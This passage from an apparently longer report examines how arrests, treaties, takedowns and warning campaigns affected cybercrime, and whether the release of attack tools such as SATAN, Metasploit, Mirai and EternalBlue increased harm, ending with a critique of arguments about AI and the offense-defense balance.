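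Significant recent convictions have generally involved defendants in countries that cooperated with American extradition requests. TechTarget says all of them did, but some defendants on its own list lived in the United States and needed no extradition. Two of these, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, worked for cybersecurity companies while they carried out ransomware attacks. TechTarget adds that the people convicted are mostly middle managers and affiliates, who carry out attacks with a group's ransomware.

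Hackers are also often caught through their accomplices. A friend of Morris called *The New York Times* to explain that the worm's author had meant no harm, and accidentally revealed Morris's initials. In 2011 the FBI identified Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacker group LulzSec, reportedly because he had once logged in to a chat server without hiding his IP address. He then became an informant, and one of the people he helped to convict was sentenced to ten years in prison. Anyone who works with others can be exposed if one of them is careless or informs on the group after being arrested. People who sell criminal services are easier still to trace, because they need customers, servers and payments, all of which leave records. In Germany, police cleared 24.7% of cases of running criminal marketplaces online, although there were only 93 such cases.

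Police can make many arrests when governments cooperate. In Operation Serengeti III, 21 countries, most of them African, made 1,462 arrests over nine weeks, according to INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026). That is more arrests than Third Way counted for the whole United States in a year. The comparison overstates how many hackers were caught, though, because many of those arrested were suspected of running investment and pension frauds rather than breaking into computers. A quarter of them were foreigners whom police arrested in Uganda in connection with such schemes, according to The Hacker News' *INTERPOL Arrests 1,462 Suspects, Disrupts 10,909 Cybercrime Networks in Global Crackdown* (2026). Courts may also acquit some of the suspects.

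### Who stays out of reach

The leaders of the biggest groups have mostly stayed free. US prosecutors indicted Maksim Yakubets of the group Evil Corp in 2019 and Dmitry Khoroshev in 2024. They allege that Khoroshev was the administrator of LockBit, a ransomware group that extracted more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims. TechTarget reports that both men are believed to be in Russia. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China.

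Ken Bagnall, whose security company works with the FBI and Europol, told TechTarget that attackers choose their victims partly by how hard it would be to prosecute the crime, and that they rent servers in countries that don't cooperate with each other. Even friendly governments can take so long to answer a request for evidence that the data no longer exist. Many victims have also failed to keep the records that a prosecutor would need.

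Hackers who work for a state are even less likely to be punished. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest such theft known. American indictments against its members have led to no arrests, and North Korea has no reason to hand over people whose thefts help pay for its weapons.

A government that protects its hackers can sometimes free them after they have been imprisoned abroad. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card numbers, was serving 27 years in the United States, one of the longest sentences any hacker has received. Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded on stolen company earnings reports, was serving nine years. Both went home in the prisoner exchange of August 2024.

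### Certainty and severity

American courts have become much harsher since Morris received probation. Sentences for fraud involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web average 36 months, compared with 22 months for other fraud. One of the heaviest recent sentences went to a Ukrainian affiliate of the REvil ransomware group, who received 13 years and seven months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. He had carried out more than 2,500 attacks, so even this sentence comes to less than two days per attack. Someone who already expects a long sentence if caught adds little to it by attacking one more victim.

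Longer sentences would add little to the expected penalty. Doubling the 36-month average would raise it from 3.4 days per reported incident to 6.8. If police made arrests at the 18% rate at which they clear property crimes, a 19-day sentence would produce the same 3.4 days as a three-year sentence does now. Judges could impose longer sentences, since 63% of the offenders in the 36-month group got less than the guidelines recommended. But longer sentences would not increase the risk for Khoroshev or Yakubets, whom no court has been able to try.

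Punishment is also slow. Buchanan was sentenced three and a half years after the last crime in his plea agreement, and about two years and five months after his arrest. Lytvynenko spent more than two years in Ireland between his arrest and his extradition. In the meantime, other members of Conti had regrouped under new names, and one of these groups changed its name again in 2024.

The average risk of arrest is low, but the risk varies greatly between criminals. A young man in Florida or Dundee who steals millions with a group of friends runs a substantial risk of prison, while the head of a ransomware group in Moscow runs very little, provided that he stays there and the Russian authorities continue to tolerate him. Either man may fear arrest more or less than his actual risk warrants, because few criminals know the statistics and people respond to the risk they think they face.

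## Did the threat of punishment reduce hacking?

Economists still start from a model of deterrence by Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*. An offender weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty he can expect, much as Jeremy Bentham had argued in the 18th century. In its simplest form, he commits the crime if

> gain > chance of punishment × cost of that punishment to him

A government can make crime less attractive by spending more on police and courts, which raises the chance of punishment, or by changing the size or form of the punishment. In the simple version of Becker's model, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. His full model allows for attitudes to risk. If offenders enjoy risk, raising the chance of punishment deters them more than raising its severity by the same proportion.

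The model correctly predicts how some cybercriminals behave, but not others. One of the estimates above put the expected penalty for a year of crime at 25 days in prison. If an offender would pay $200 to avoid each day, the penalty is equivalent to losing $5,000 a year. The model therefore predicts that the owner of a large booter, who might earn thousands of dollars a month, will carry on, and that a forum moderator earning $20 a month will quit. Owners often did carry on, but people also kept taking the moderators' jobs, perhaps because they thought they would never be arrested.

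Research on ordinary crime also contradicts the idea that the chance of being caught and the severity of punishment are interchangeable. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 2013, and NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin reached the same conclusion in a later review of work since the 1960s, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence is based on certainty of apprehension, not severity of punishment*. One explanation is that an arrest brings shame and other social consequences however short the sentence is. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks certainty first, swiftness second and severity last, and adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they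 break rules.

Hackers' estimates of their own risk varied widely. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) reproduces posts from a hacker forum, mostly from 2008 to 2011. One person put the chance that the authorities would come for a hacker at 10–20% in the United States and 40–50% in Europe. Another wrote, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." Some used their knowledge of the law to avoid it. One correctly explained why the United States couldn't prosecute the author of the Love Bug, and others recommended connecting through countries that don't cooperate with each other. The posts aren't a representative sample, but they make it hard to believe that hackers agreed on the odds.

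Attacks can fall after a police operation for reasons other than deterrence. Suppose police arrest the owner of a booter and shut down his website. He can't run it from a cell, which criminologists call incapacitation. His customers lose the service they had paid for, so the arrest also disrupts the market. If they switch to a rival site or pick victims in another country, the operation has only displaced the crime. Deterrence happens when another owner reads about the arrest and closes his own site, or when a teenager decides not to buy an attack because he is afraid of the police. Most operations have several of these effects at once.

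### Warnings shown to intruders

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two randomized experiments on computers set up solely to be attacked. To isolate the effect of the threat, some of the computers displayed a warning banner after an intruder broke in and the others did not. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions. The second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

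The banner shortened intruders' visits by a statistically significant amount, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders limit their crimes without giving them up. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker if the computer had a fast connection. Becker's model would predict this, because a fast machine is worth more to someone who wants to use it for further attacks.

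The number of intrusions unsurprisingly stayed the same. Intruders saw the banner only after they had broken in, so it could not have prevented a first intrusion. Many intrusions also start with a program that scans the Internet and guesses passwords, and a warning has no effect on a program.

Later experiments by members of the same team produced weaker results. *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) found that a surveillance banner made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. On later visits, the banner's effect depended on whether someone had typed commands before. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues call this "modest support" for restrictive deterrence. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that in another study, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, a banner had no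 statistically significant effect on whether intruders looked around the system or changed file permissions.

These are the best-designed studies of deterrence in hacking, but they tested a very mild threat on people who had broken into unimportant computers. According to START, a University of Maryland research center that helped fund the work, Maimon excluded government and financial networks from his conclusions because they attract more sophisticated hackers.

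### The Budapest Convention

A treaty is a more serious threat than a warning banner because it helps police in one country obtain evidence and suspects from another. Hui and colleagues tested whether the Budapest Convention reduced attacks that flood a target with traffic by comparing countries that enforced the convention with countries that did not. Their sample covered attacks on victims in 106 countries, recorded on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

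Enforcing the convention was associated with an average fall of 11.8% in attacks, according to a summary from Hui's university, HKUST (2017). Of the 23 countries that had joined, 12 had reservations, which let them opt out of particular duties, and these countries saw no decline. In countries that enforced the whole convention, attacks fell by up to 68.7%. One of the reservations that mattered concerned preserving stored data for investigators abroad, which suggests that attackers cared about whether police could work together across borders. Such cooperation affects the certainty of punishment rather than its severity, so this result is what Nagin would expect.

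Attacks also rose in countries that did not enforce the convention, which the researchers attribute partly to displacement. Comparing members with non-members can therefore overstate how much the convention reduced attacks. Suppose two countries have 1,000 attacks each, one joins the convention, and attackers redirect 60 of its attacks to the other. The member then has 940 attacks and the non-member 1,060, a difference of 11%, although the total is still 2,000. Displacement may not explain all of the measured effect, but the convention probably benefited the world less than it benefited its members.

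An earlier paper, *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), measured attacks by country of origin, covering 62 countries from 2003 to 2007. It found that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by about 16–25%. This is closer to what deterrence should look like, since a law threatens the people who live under it. However, the country of origin is uncertain because attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries.

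Neither study could assign countries to the treaty at random, and a government that joins is probably also doing other things about computer crime, such as training police. The largest estimate comes from only 11 countries that joined without reservations, in years before booters became a big business.

### Arrests and takedowns

The effect of police work is easier to measure for booters because researchers can count their attacks week by week. *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 paper by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, used attack counts from two sources. The first was a network of decoy computers that recorded attacks when booters tried to bounce traffic off them, and the second was the running totals that booters displayed on their own websites to impress customers. Both counts fell sharply at the same times, which makes it less likely that the declines were errors in the data.

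The researchers modeled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for school holidays. They identified periods when attacks were significantly below the model's prediction, then looked for events that might explain them and found five. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to study two later waves of takedowns. The last column in this table multiplies the fall in attacks by its duration to estimate roughly how many ordinary weeks' worth of attacks each event might have prevented.

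| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser takedown, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Second Mirai sentencing, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
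| FBI seizes 49 booter domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Authorities seize 13 booter domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | None |

Even the most successful event prevented less than a month's worth of attacks. In that case, HackForums, a large English-language forum, closed the section where booters advertised, after its owner spoke by telephone with an FBI agent. The closure was not a punishment, but it removed the place where customers found and compared booters. Some customers moved to a new forum, but it attracted only about 800 members.

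The evidence that court cases reduced attacks is poor. After a British 19-year-old received a suspended sentence in the vDOS case, attacks fell by 20% on victims in Britain and by 37% on victims in Russia, while the change in the United States was too small to distinguish from chance. Collier and colleagues assume that most attackers live in the same country as their victims. If so, a suspended sentence in Britain would have deterred attackers in Russia more than attackers in Britain, which is hard to believe.

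The results were just as odd for Mirai, a botnet that had briefly knocked Twitter and Netflix offline. In September 2018, a court gave its three young authors probation, and attacks did not fall significantly. In October, another court sentenced one of them to six months of home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million in restitution, and attacks then fell by 40%. But other things were disrupting the booter market at the time, and Collier and colleagues conclude that reports of sentencing had no consistent effect.

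Their method also makes it more likely that some matches are coincidences, since they found the declines first and looked for explanations afterwards. Their timeline marks about a dozen arrests, sentencings and shutdowns in the period they modeled, and most have no matching decline. One unmatched event was an international operation in December 2016 in which police arrested 34 people and cautioned or interviewed 101. Attacks were already low then because of the HackForums closure, so the operation may have had an effect that the model could not separate from the closure's.

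Punishment can also provoke people. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, then the largest booter, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks, while attacks on most other countries fell. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to reprisals. They also cite Isak Ladegaard's research on online drug markets, where revenue seemed to rise after a well-publicized sentencing.

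The December 2018 operation is better evidence for enforcement. The FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 domains just before Christmas, when demand peaks. Seven services went offline at once, and those that opened over the next few weeks attracted little business. Growth resumed only in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. But removing two of the three largest booters would reduce attacks even if it deterred nobody. The researchers could not say whether arrests had any effect beyond that of the takedowns, except to stop the same operator from reopening the next day.

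### A bigger operation with a smaller effect

The December 2022 wave was much larger. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. Twenty-five of the booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, but visits to their new sites were 80–90% lower than visits to the old ones.

In all four datasets that Vu and colleagues examined, at least some types of attack fell significantly, then rebounded within about six weeks. This recovery, despite the lost customers, suggests that people found other booters or other methods. Two large booters that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new small services replaced those that didn't.

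Christmas may also explain part of the decline. Attacks had fallen in two of the four datasets around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. The second wave of takedowns, in May 2023, was not near Christmas, and it had no clear effect on attacks. All 11 booters seized in that wave returned, including nine that the FBI had already seized in December. The people who had stayed in business after the first wave were better prepared for the second. Some bought a new domain and had a working site on it within an hour.

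Even so, some operators seem to have been deterred. Twenty-three of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned. Most disappeared without explanation, but the operators of two said openly that they were giving up. Messages in the booters' chat channels described the income as risky and unsustainable because of police action, offered a booter's source code for sale, or advertised for freelance programming work. A few other booters had left the market shortly before the seizures. Police had arrested only a handful of people, so arrests can't account for most of these departures. But operators who lost their websites and most of their customers also had a good commercial reason to quit.

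Opinion on HackForums had changed as well. Five years earlier, posters had mostly mocked British police as unskilled. After the takedowns, they more often wrote that flooding attacks were illegal and that they feared arrest. There were few such posts, and attacks had recovered by then, so the people who feared arrest either were not buying many attacks or kept buying them anyway.

### Advertisements and fake booters

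The most interesting result in *Booting the Booters* comes from a campaign that involved no arrests. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States through 2017. During the campaign, growth accelerated in the United States but stopped in Britain, where it resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. According to Vu and colleagues, the whole campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

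The comparison with the United States is useful because the two countries share a language and many of the same forums. But it still compares a single country that ran the campaign with its neighbors, and the vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just before the campaign began. Similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed short-term results.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the campaign worked by making people recalculate their risks. Booter users widely believed that the attacks did little harm and were practically legal, and the advertisements contradicted this. The researchers think the advertisements mainly discouraged people who had not started yet. This explanation overlaps with deterrence, because someone who believes an act is legal expects no punishment, and learning that it is a crime makes punishment seem more likely. But learning this also gives people who prefer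 to obey the law a reason not to commit it, even if they don't expect to be caught.

In 2022, the NCA went further and set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week. Police wanted customers to wonder whether the next booter was real. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that this kind of distrust can be a powerful deterrent, although its attack figures show no lasting decline.

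Police have since put even more effort into warnings. In an April 2026 operation, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to people they had identified as booter users, made four arrests and took down 53 domains, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). A personal letter should raise the perceived chance of being caught more than an advertisement does, because it proves that the police know who the recipient is. However, these figures only count police actions and don't show whether the recipients stopped.

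Making payment more difficult can have a large effect without any threat of punishment, and may be enough to make casual customers give up. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through it switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Most of the others either weren't interested enough to learn a new way to pay or found another service.

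### The LockBit operation

Ransomware operators are harder for the police to deter than booter owners, since they earn far more and are often out of reach. In February 2024, the NCA and its partners seized the LockBit group's servers in Operation Cronos. They took over the group's website and used it to publish what they had learned. They also left a message telling affiliates who logged in that the police had their details.

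LockBit was online again a week later, as Vu and colleagues note, but it did not regain its former position. In May 2024 the NCA put the number of active affiliates at 69, down from 194 before the operation. This drop is probably the best sign that the operation frightened anyone, but it includes some affiliates who went to work with rivals such as RansomHub, and we can't tell from the two counts how many quit altogether.

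Ransomware payments also fell across the whole industry. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, a drop of 35%. Its first estimate for 2025 was about $820 million, even though ransomware groups claimed many more victims that year. The fall in payments lasted much longer than the fall in booter attacks, but the number of ransomware attacks did not fall with it.

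Deterrence is therefore a weak explanation for the lower payments. If fear of the police had driven criminals out of ransomware, there should have been fewer victims. A better explanation is that a smaller share of victims paid, perhaps because they had backups or no longer trusted the criminals to keep their promises. Governments also imposed sanctions on LockBit's alleged leader, which made it legally risky to pay his group. Another large group, BlackCat, shut down in March 2024 after apparently keeping a ransom it owed to an affiliate, which damaged trust among ransomware criminals without police involvement.

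Disruption may still matter more for ransomware than for booters. A booter customer risks a few dollars on an unfamiliar site, whereas a ransomware affiliate trusts the group with his identity and his share of what may be millions. Once he sees his username in a police message, he has good reason to doubt that the group can protect him. Vu and colleagues see the LockBit operation as part of a wider shift toward using such tactics against criminals the police cannot arrest.

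### Who responded

Threats seem to have worked best on the people with the least invested in crime. The British advertisements apparently worked on people who had not yet bought an attack. Visitors to the seized booters took few precautions. Only about 2% of their visits came through public proxies, which hide a user's address, and none came through Tor, a network designed for anonymity. Light Blue Touchpaper concludes that typical customers are young and inexperienced. Police could identify many of these customers but usually prefer to warn them, believing that most are minors.

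Operators with a realistic alternative also responded to the threat of punishment. They had a career, or could expect one, that an arrest would threaten. Some went looking for programming work, which fits Lusthaus's argument that good jobs keep skilled people out of cybercrime.

Committed operators adapted by buying domains in advance, erasing their logs and compensating customers for lost time. By the second wave, fewer had domains registered in the United States, where the FBI could seize them most easily. Threats also can't deter people who don't notice them. One account sent attack requests to a seized booter for months, apparently from software whose owner hadn't realized the service was gone.

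The booter data can't confirm that the threat of punishment has the least effect in countries that refuse to extradite hackers. Collier and colleagues report that the Webstresser takedown had no significant effect on attacks in Russia, but their estimate there was a fall of 16%, close to the worldwide 21%, with an uncertainty range that included both zero and a fall of a third. The Budapest Convention study is better evidence that safe havens weaken deterrence, because it found no decline in countries that limited their cooperation.

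These results fall well short of what the optimists' argument might need. In the made-up example where AI multiplies attacks a hundredfold, the law would have to stop 95% of capable people even if defenders improved a great deal. The operations against booters reduced attacks by 20–40% for a few weeks. Most of these operations combined several tactics, so fear of punishment accounts for only part of that reduction.

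However, these studies all measure the effect of adding something, such as a treaty, a takedown or a warning, and none measures how many people would hack if it were legal. That number could be large, and the people whom the law already deters would not appear in any dataset of attacks. The British campaign seems to have reached some such people, potential customers who stayed away once they learned that booting was a crime. But they might have paid a few dollars to disconnect an opponent from a video game, so their response is weak evidence of how the law affects someone who expects to earn millions or wants to cause a disaster.

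## Did harm rise when attack tools became cheap and public?

Several times since the 1990s, someone has published or leaked an attack tool that many more people could then use at little or no cost. Each release is a rough test of what happens when the ability to attack stops being scarce. It is rough because nobody can observe the same years without the release, and because the Internet was growing quickly throughout.

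### SATAN

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), which checked networked computers for known security flaws. *What SATAN Is* (1995), a message from March of that year, says the program reported flaws "without actually exploiting them" and taught users how to fix them. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that the flaws were already public but hard to find and collate, so in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. SATAN gave the same knowledge to anyone with a Unix machine, which in 1995 mostly meant people at universities and large companies.

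Newspapers expected SATAN to cause serious harm. *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection on Farmer's website, includes comparisons of its release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses and handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the plan to release it. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of security incidents, examined a test version of SATAN and published an advisory about it.

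The predicted wave of attacks did not come. Within days, the developer of a competing program joked on a security mailing list that the Internet had survived the "hordes of hackers armed with SATAN". Ley (1995), who worked for a German incident response team, accused him of bias but reported no wave of attacks either. CERT/CC counted 2,340 incidents in 1994, 2,412 in 1995 and 2,573 in 1996. In *Security Incidents on the Internet*, Howard (1998) reviewed the center's records and found slightly fewer incidents in 1995 than in 1994. He estimated that a typical computer on the Internet was involved in at most one incident every 45 years.

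The administrators who used SATAN to fix their systems deserve little of the credit, because they had not fixed very much. For *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, Farmer (1996) checked about 2,200 computers 20 months after the release, most of them hosting the websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organizations. According to the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, up to 65% of the prominent sites had significant flaws, compared with 33% of randomly chosen computers. An intruder could have broken into about half of the flawed prominent sites with almost no effort.

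The tool was public and the targets were weak, but little harm followed. Farmer explained that intruders had so far been "generally benign", and that breaking into a bank's website didn't let anyone steal money, because the site was mostly an advertisement. He feared that this would change once money moved onto the Internet. His explanation fits the earlier finding that the difficulty of getting paid held back ordinary computer crime. It also means that the lack of much harm after SATAN's release is weak evidence about periods when attackers can make money.

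Reported incidents rose sharply within a few years. CERT/CC counted 9,859 in 1999 and 137,529 in 2003. The 2003 count was 57 times the 1995 count, while the number of computers on the Internet grew roughly thirtyfold over the same period. CERT/CC then stopped publishing the count, explaining that automated tools had made attacks so common that the number of reports was no longer much use for assessing their scope or impact. One incident could involve a single computer or thousands, so these figures don't measure damage. But they suggest that attacks eventually grew faster than the Internet once attackers automated them.

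### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

SATAN only found flaws. Publishing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws, is more controversial. In January 2003, the Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems. Its author based it largely on code that the researcher David Litchfield had presented at a conference to demonstrate a flaw. Litchfield later said that the worm "shook my academic bubble". Microsoft had released a fix six months before the worm appeared, but many administrators hadn't installed it.

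Nine months after Slammer, HD Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits with a common interface. Moore was a penetration tester, whom companies paid to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that his team relied on unreliable public exploits that it had to modify for every job. The first version of Metasploit had 11 exploits, and most people who noticed it told him it was a terrible idea or badly made. Critics dismissed the second version as a tool for script kiddies. Professionals adopted it anyway, and the security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009. A few years later, about 65,000 people downloaded the installer in a typical month, according to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*.

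In TechTarget's interviews, Pete Lindstrom, a security analyst, argued that any one organization could lower its own risk with Metasploit, but that the tool raised the overall risk because attackers could use a new exploit before most organizations had installed the fix. Joshua Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of casual attackers grows at the same rate as Metasploit. Moore replied that criminals were already using nearly all the recent exploits for browsers and similar programs before he added them to Metasploit.

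Both sides could be right about different exploits. Publishing an exploit adds little danger if criminals already use it widely, but a great deal if only one group has it. To tell which effect was larger, we would need to know how many break-ins there would have been without Metasploit, and nobody has measured that. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, was once sure that Metasploit increased risk. He came to think that it also pushed system owners to strengthen their defenses, and that nobody understood the combined effect well enough to say whether it raised or lowered risk.

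There is better evidence that criminals adopted professional tools. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that penetration testers use to imitate an intruder already inside a network. A license costs thousands of dollars a year, but criminals used pirated copies. In 2020, unaltered copies of Cobalt Strike ran on 13.5% of the servers that the security company Recorded Future identified as controlling attacks. Cobalt Strike and Metasploit together accounted for about a quarter of the servers, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, which attributes the tools' popularity to graphical interfaces and thorough documentation that even fairly inexperienced attackers could follow. State-sponsored hackers also used both tools.

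These figures count servers rather than crimes, and unaltered copies of a famous program are the easiest to recognize. They also can't show that Cobalt Strike caused additional attacks, since a ransomware crew without it would probably have used something else. It may mainly have saved competent criminals the work of writing and maintaining their own software.

Borrowed tools can also expose attackers. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer mapped which groups used which public attack tools (Virus Bulletin, *VB2020 presentation & paper*, 2020). By searching for one public software library, Intezer found malware samples from North Korea's Lazarus Group that had gone almost undetected, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*.

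Action against the pirated copies took much longer. Cobalt Strike went on sale in 2012. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, and Microsoft obtained an American court order against servers running pirated copies, and in 2024 an international police operation took down 593 more. Fortra later said that the number of unauthorized copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. If so, defenders can stop many criminals from using a tool, but in this case they began more than a decade after its launch.

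### Mirai and the NSA's exploit

Unlike Farmer and Moore, Mirai's three creators wrote their program for crime. It built a botnet out of cameras, routers and similar devices whose owners had never changed the factory passwords. On September 30, 2016, one of the creators posted the source code on HackForums, probably to make it harder to prove that the original botnet was his.

Other people were soon running their own versions. On October 21, one version flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic and caused the Twitter and Netflix outages mentioned earlier. The group behind the attack had been aiming at Sony's PlayStation Network, and one participant who later pleaded guilty was a minor at the time. In November, British hacker Daniel Kaye knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline while trying to add their routers to his botnet. He needed the botnet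 to attack a Liberian phone company on behalf of one of its competitors.

Of all these releases, Mirai best fits the fear that public tools will let unskilled people do damage far beyond their own ability. The damage was wide but mostly short-lived. Device security improved slowly, because few people update a camera and laws against shared factory passwords took effect only in 2020 in California and 2024 in Britain. Companies that absorb floods of traffic for websites adapted faster. In 2025, the network company Cloudflare automatically blocked floods of nearly 30 terabits per second from Aisuru, a botnet built partly on Mirai's code. Those floods were about 25 times the size reported for the Dyn attack.

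The most expensive release was of a tool developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier. On May 12, WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, had stopped the attack within hours by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before spreading.

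NotPetya followed on June 27. Its makers disguised it as ransomware, but it destroyed data and left victims no real way to recover it. They planted it in Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there through the networks of international companies such as the shipping line Maersk. It used EternalBlue and also stole passwords from infected machines, so it could reach computers whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

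The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The worst harm from the leak therefore came from states that already had skilled hackers. Judging a tool's danger mainly by how much it helps novices can miss this kind of harm. EternalBlue saved two governments the work of finding a powerful exploit themselves, and they were willing to do far more damage than a typical criminal who had to make a profit.

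In Slammer, WannaCry and to some extent NotPetya, the problem was that defenders had been slow to install fixes that already existed. An attacker can use a published exploit the same day, while a hospital may need months to test an update and install it on every machine. A tool equally available to both sides can still favor the attacker until the update is installed.

### Attempts to ban the tools

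Governments have tried to keep attack tools from criminals since the Budapest Convention of 2001. Article 6 of the convention requires members to criminalize making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime, but exempts authorized testing. This distinction is difficult to apply because a program made for criminals can be identical to one made for penetration testers.

Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, took effect in 2007. It punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Researchers objected that a program's purpose depends on who uses it, since an administrator looking for weak passwords runs the same password cracker as a thief. Some German developers moved their tools to websites abroad. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint against the law,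 but said it does not cover a dual-use program merely because criminals could use it. The program's developer must have intended it for committing crimes. That protected researchers and left tools like Metasploit legal.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, also covers people who supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer crime. Anyone who publishes a popular security tool can guess that some criminal will use it, so researchers feared the wording could make them offenders. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely sold and has substantial legitimate uses. The law has worked better against people who plainly sell to criminals. Adam Mudd, who had started a booter as a teenager, pleaded guilty to charges that included supplying a tool for computer crime, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to two years.

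Export controls on hacking software were meant to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to them in 2013. Researchers pointed out that the wording could also require a license to send details of a flaw to a colleague or a software company abroad. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The United States abandoned its first draft of the rules after hundreds of objections, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

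Moore told TechTarget that security awareness and innovation had declined markedly in countries with the harshest rules, but he gave no figures. There is also no good evidence that any of these laws reduced attacks. They couldn't have done much about the worst releases, because Mirai's creators were already breaking the law, and EternalBlue leaked even though the NSA had kept it secret under much stricter rules than any of these.

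### The argument from cheap computing

In 2023, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued from the longer history of computing that the offense-defense balance has survived several technological revolutions, so people who expect AI to upset it have the burden of proof. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Cyberattacks continue, but they have not caused the disaster that someone in the 1970s would probably have predicted on learning that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced.

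He finds the same stability elsewhere. The rate of death in war had almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, despite enormous changes in weapons. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He thinks this may be because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and a hacker has to protect his own machines, so a technology that favors attack doesn't give either side a lasting advantage.

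Tabarrok is right that forecasts of doom deserve suspicion, as the panic about SATAN shows. But cheap computing is a poor test of what happens when attacks become easier, because criminals seldom lacked computing power. People still had to recruit money mules, work out which suppliers to trust and spend weeks gaining a victim's confidence. Where computing power and bandwidth did limit attackers, as with spam and floods of traffic, attacks grew enormously. AI might matter more than earlier falls in the cost of computing because it can use computing power to do work that used to take a person.

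The tool releases come closer to a fair test, since they reduced the skill an attacker needed. But a criminal with Metasploit still had to choose a target, look around its network and negotiate with the victim. None of these releases greatly reduced that work, so the historical record doesn't show how much harm would follow if AI did.

The explanation that attackers must also defend themselves fits governments much better than criminals. A ransomware gang has only a few rented servers to protect, while its victims include hospitals and factories. War deaths are also a doubtful measure of the offense-defense balance, because armies change their tactics and governments decide when to fight. Cannons made castles nearly useless, and machine guns and barbed wire later favored defenders, but neither change would necessarily show up in long-run death rates. The balance between states can hold even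 while lone attackers become much more dangerous, as happened when insurgents learned to make roadside bombs.

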